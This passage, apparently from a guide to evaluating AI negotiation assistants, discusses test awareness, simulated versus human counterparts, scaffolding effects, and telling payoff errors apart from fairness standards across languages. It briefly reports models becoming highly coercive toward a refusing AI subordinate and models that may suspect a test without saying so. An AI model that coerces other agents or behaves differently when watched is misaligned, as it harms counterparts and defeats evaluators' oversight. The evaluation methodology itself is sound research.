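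Models sometimes suspect they are being tested, and the wording of a scenario can make this more likely. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test of whether one AI will threaten another that refuses a task. When the prompt described the two as manager and subordinate instead of peers, every model from outside Anthropic became highly coercive, but suspicion of a test also rose, so it is hard to know how much of the coercion would occur in real use. An exaggeratedly greedy counterpart could cause the same problem, since an assistant may hold firm against a bluffer it recognizes as staged but give in to a real one. The developer can compare sessions in which the assistant's reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, although an assistant may suspect a test without writing that down. Real deals for small sums, like those in Project Deal, would be a better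 check.

Simulated people may be too agreeable or too consistent, and the human sessions show how much this matters. If the assistant reaches a deal with 95% of simulated equal-splitters but only 70% of real ones, the developer shouldn't use the simulated ones to choose between agents. People may also bargain differently when they know they face a machine, so human counterparts should hear the same thing about the assistant in the test as in real use.

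The software around the model can change the ranking too. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites a study that reproduced an earlier negotiation benchmark and found that results can depend on the model and the configuration. When Zhu and colleagues added modules for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents increased their joint gain from 80% to 90% of the possible total. ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh in the cases with several issues. A developer should therefore test the whole product, including its prompts and tools.

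Evaluators can mistake a model's errors for a fairness standard. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 computed its payoffs correctly only 5.4% of the time. An agent that makes such errors may concede 100 dollars because it miscalculated. Changing the language makes errors harder to distinguish from fairness standards. Language can shift a model's offers, as Sinha and colleagues found, but it can also make the model worse at reading the job description.

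Suppose that in English the assistant reaches agreement in 95% of baseline sessions, where the two sides share a standard, and 90% of sessions where they don't. If the figures in Gujarati are 85% and 80%, it is worse at negotiating in Gujarati but no worse at handling the clash. If they are 85% and 60%, the clash lowers its agreement rate by 25 points, compared with 5 in English. That larger drop could still come from weaker Gujarati, because a dispute over principles takes more reading and writing than a simple agreement. The developer should therefore also ask the assistant, in each language, to state the counterpart's argument and work out the split it implies.
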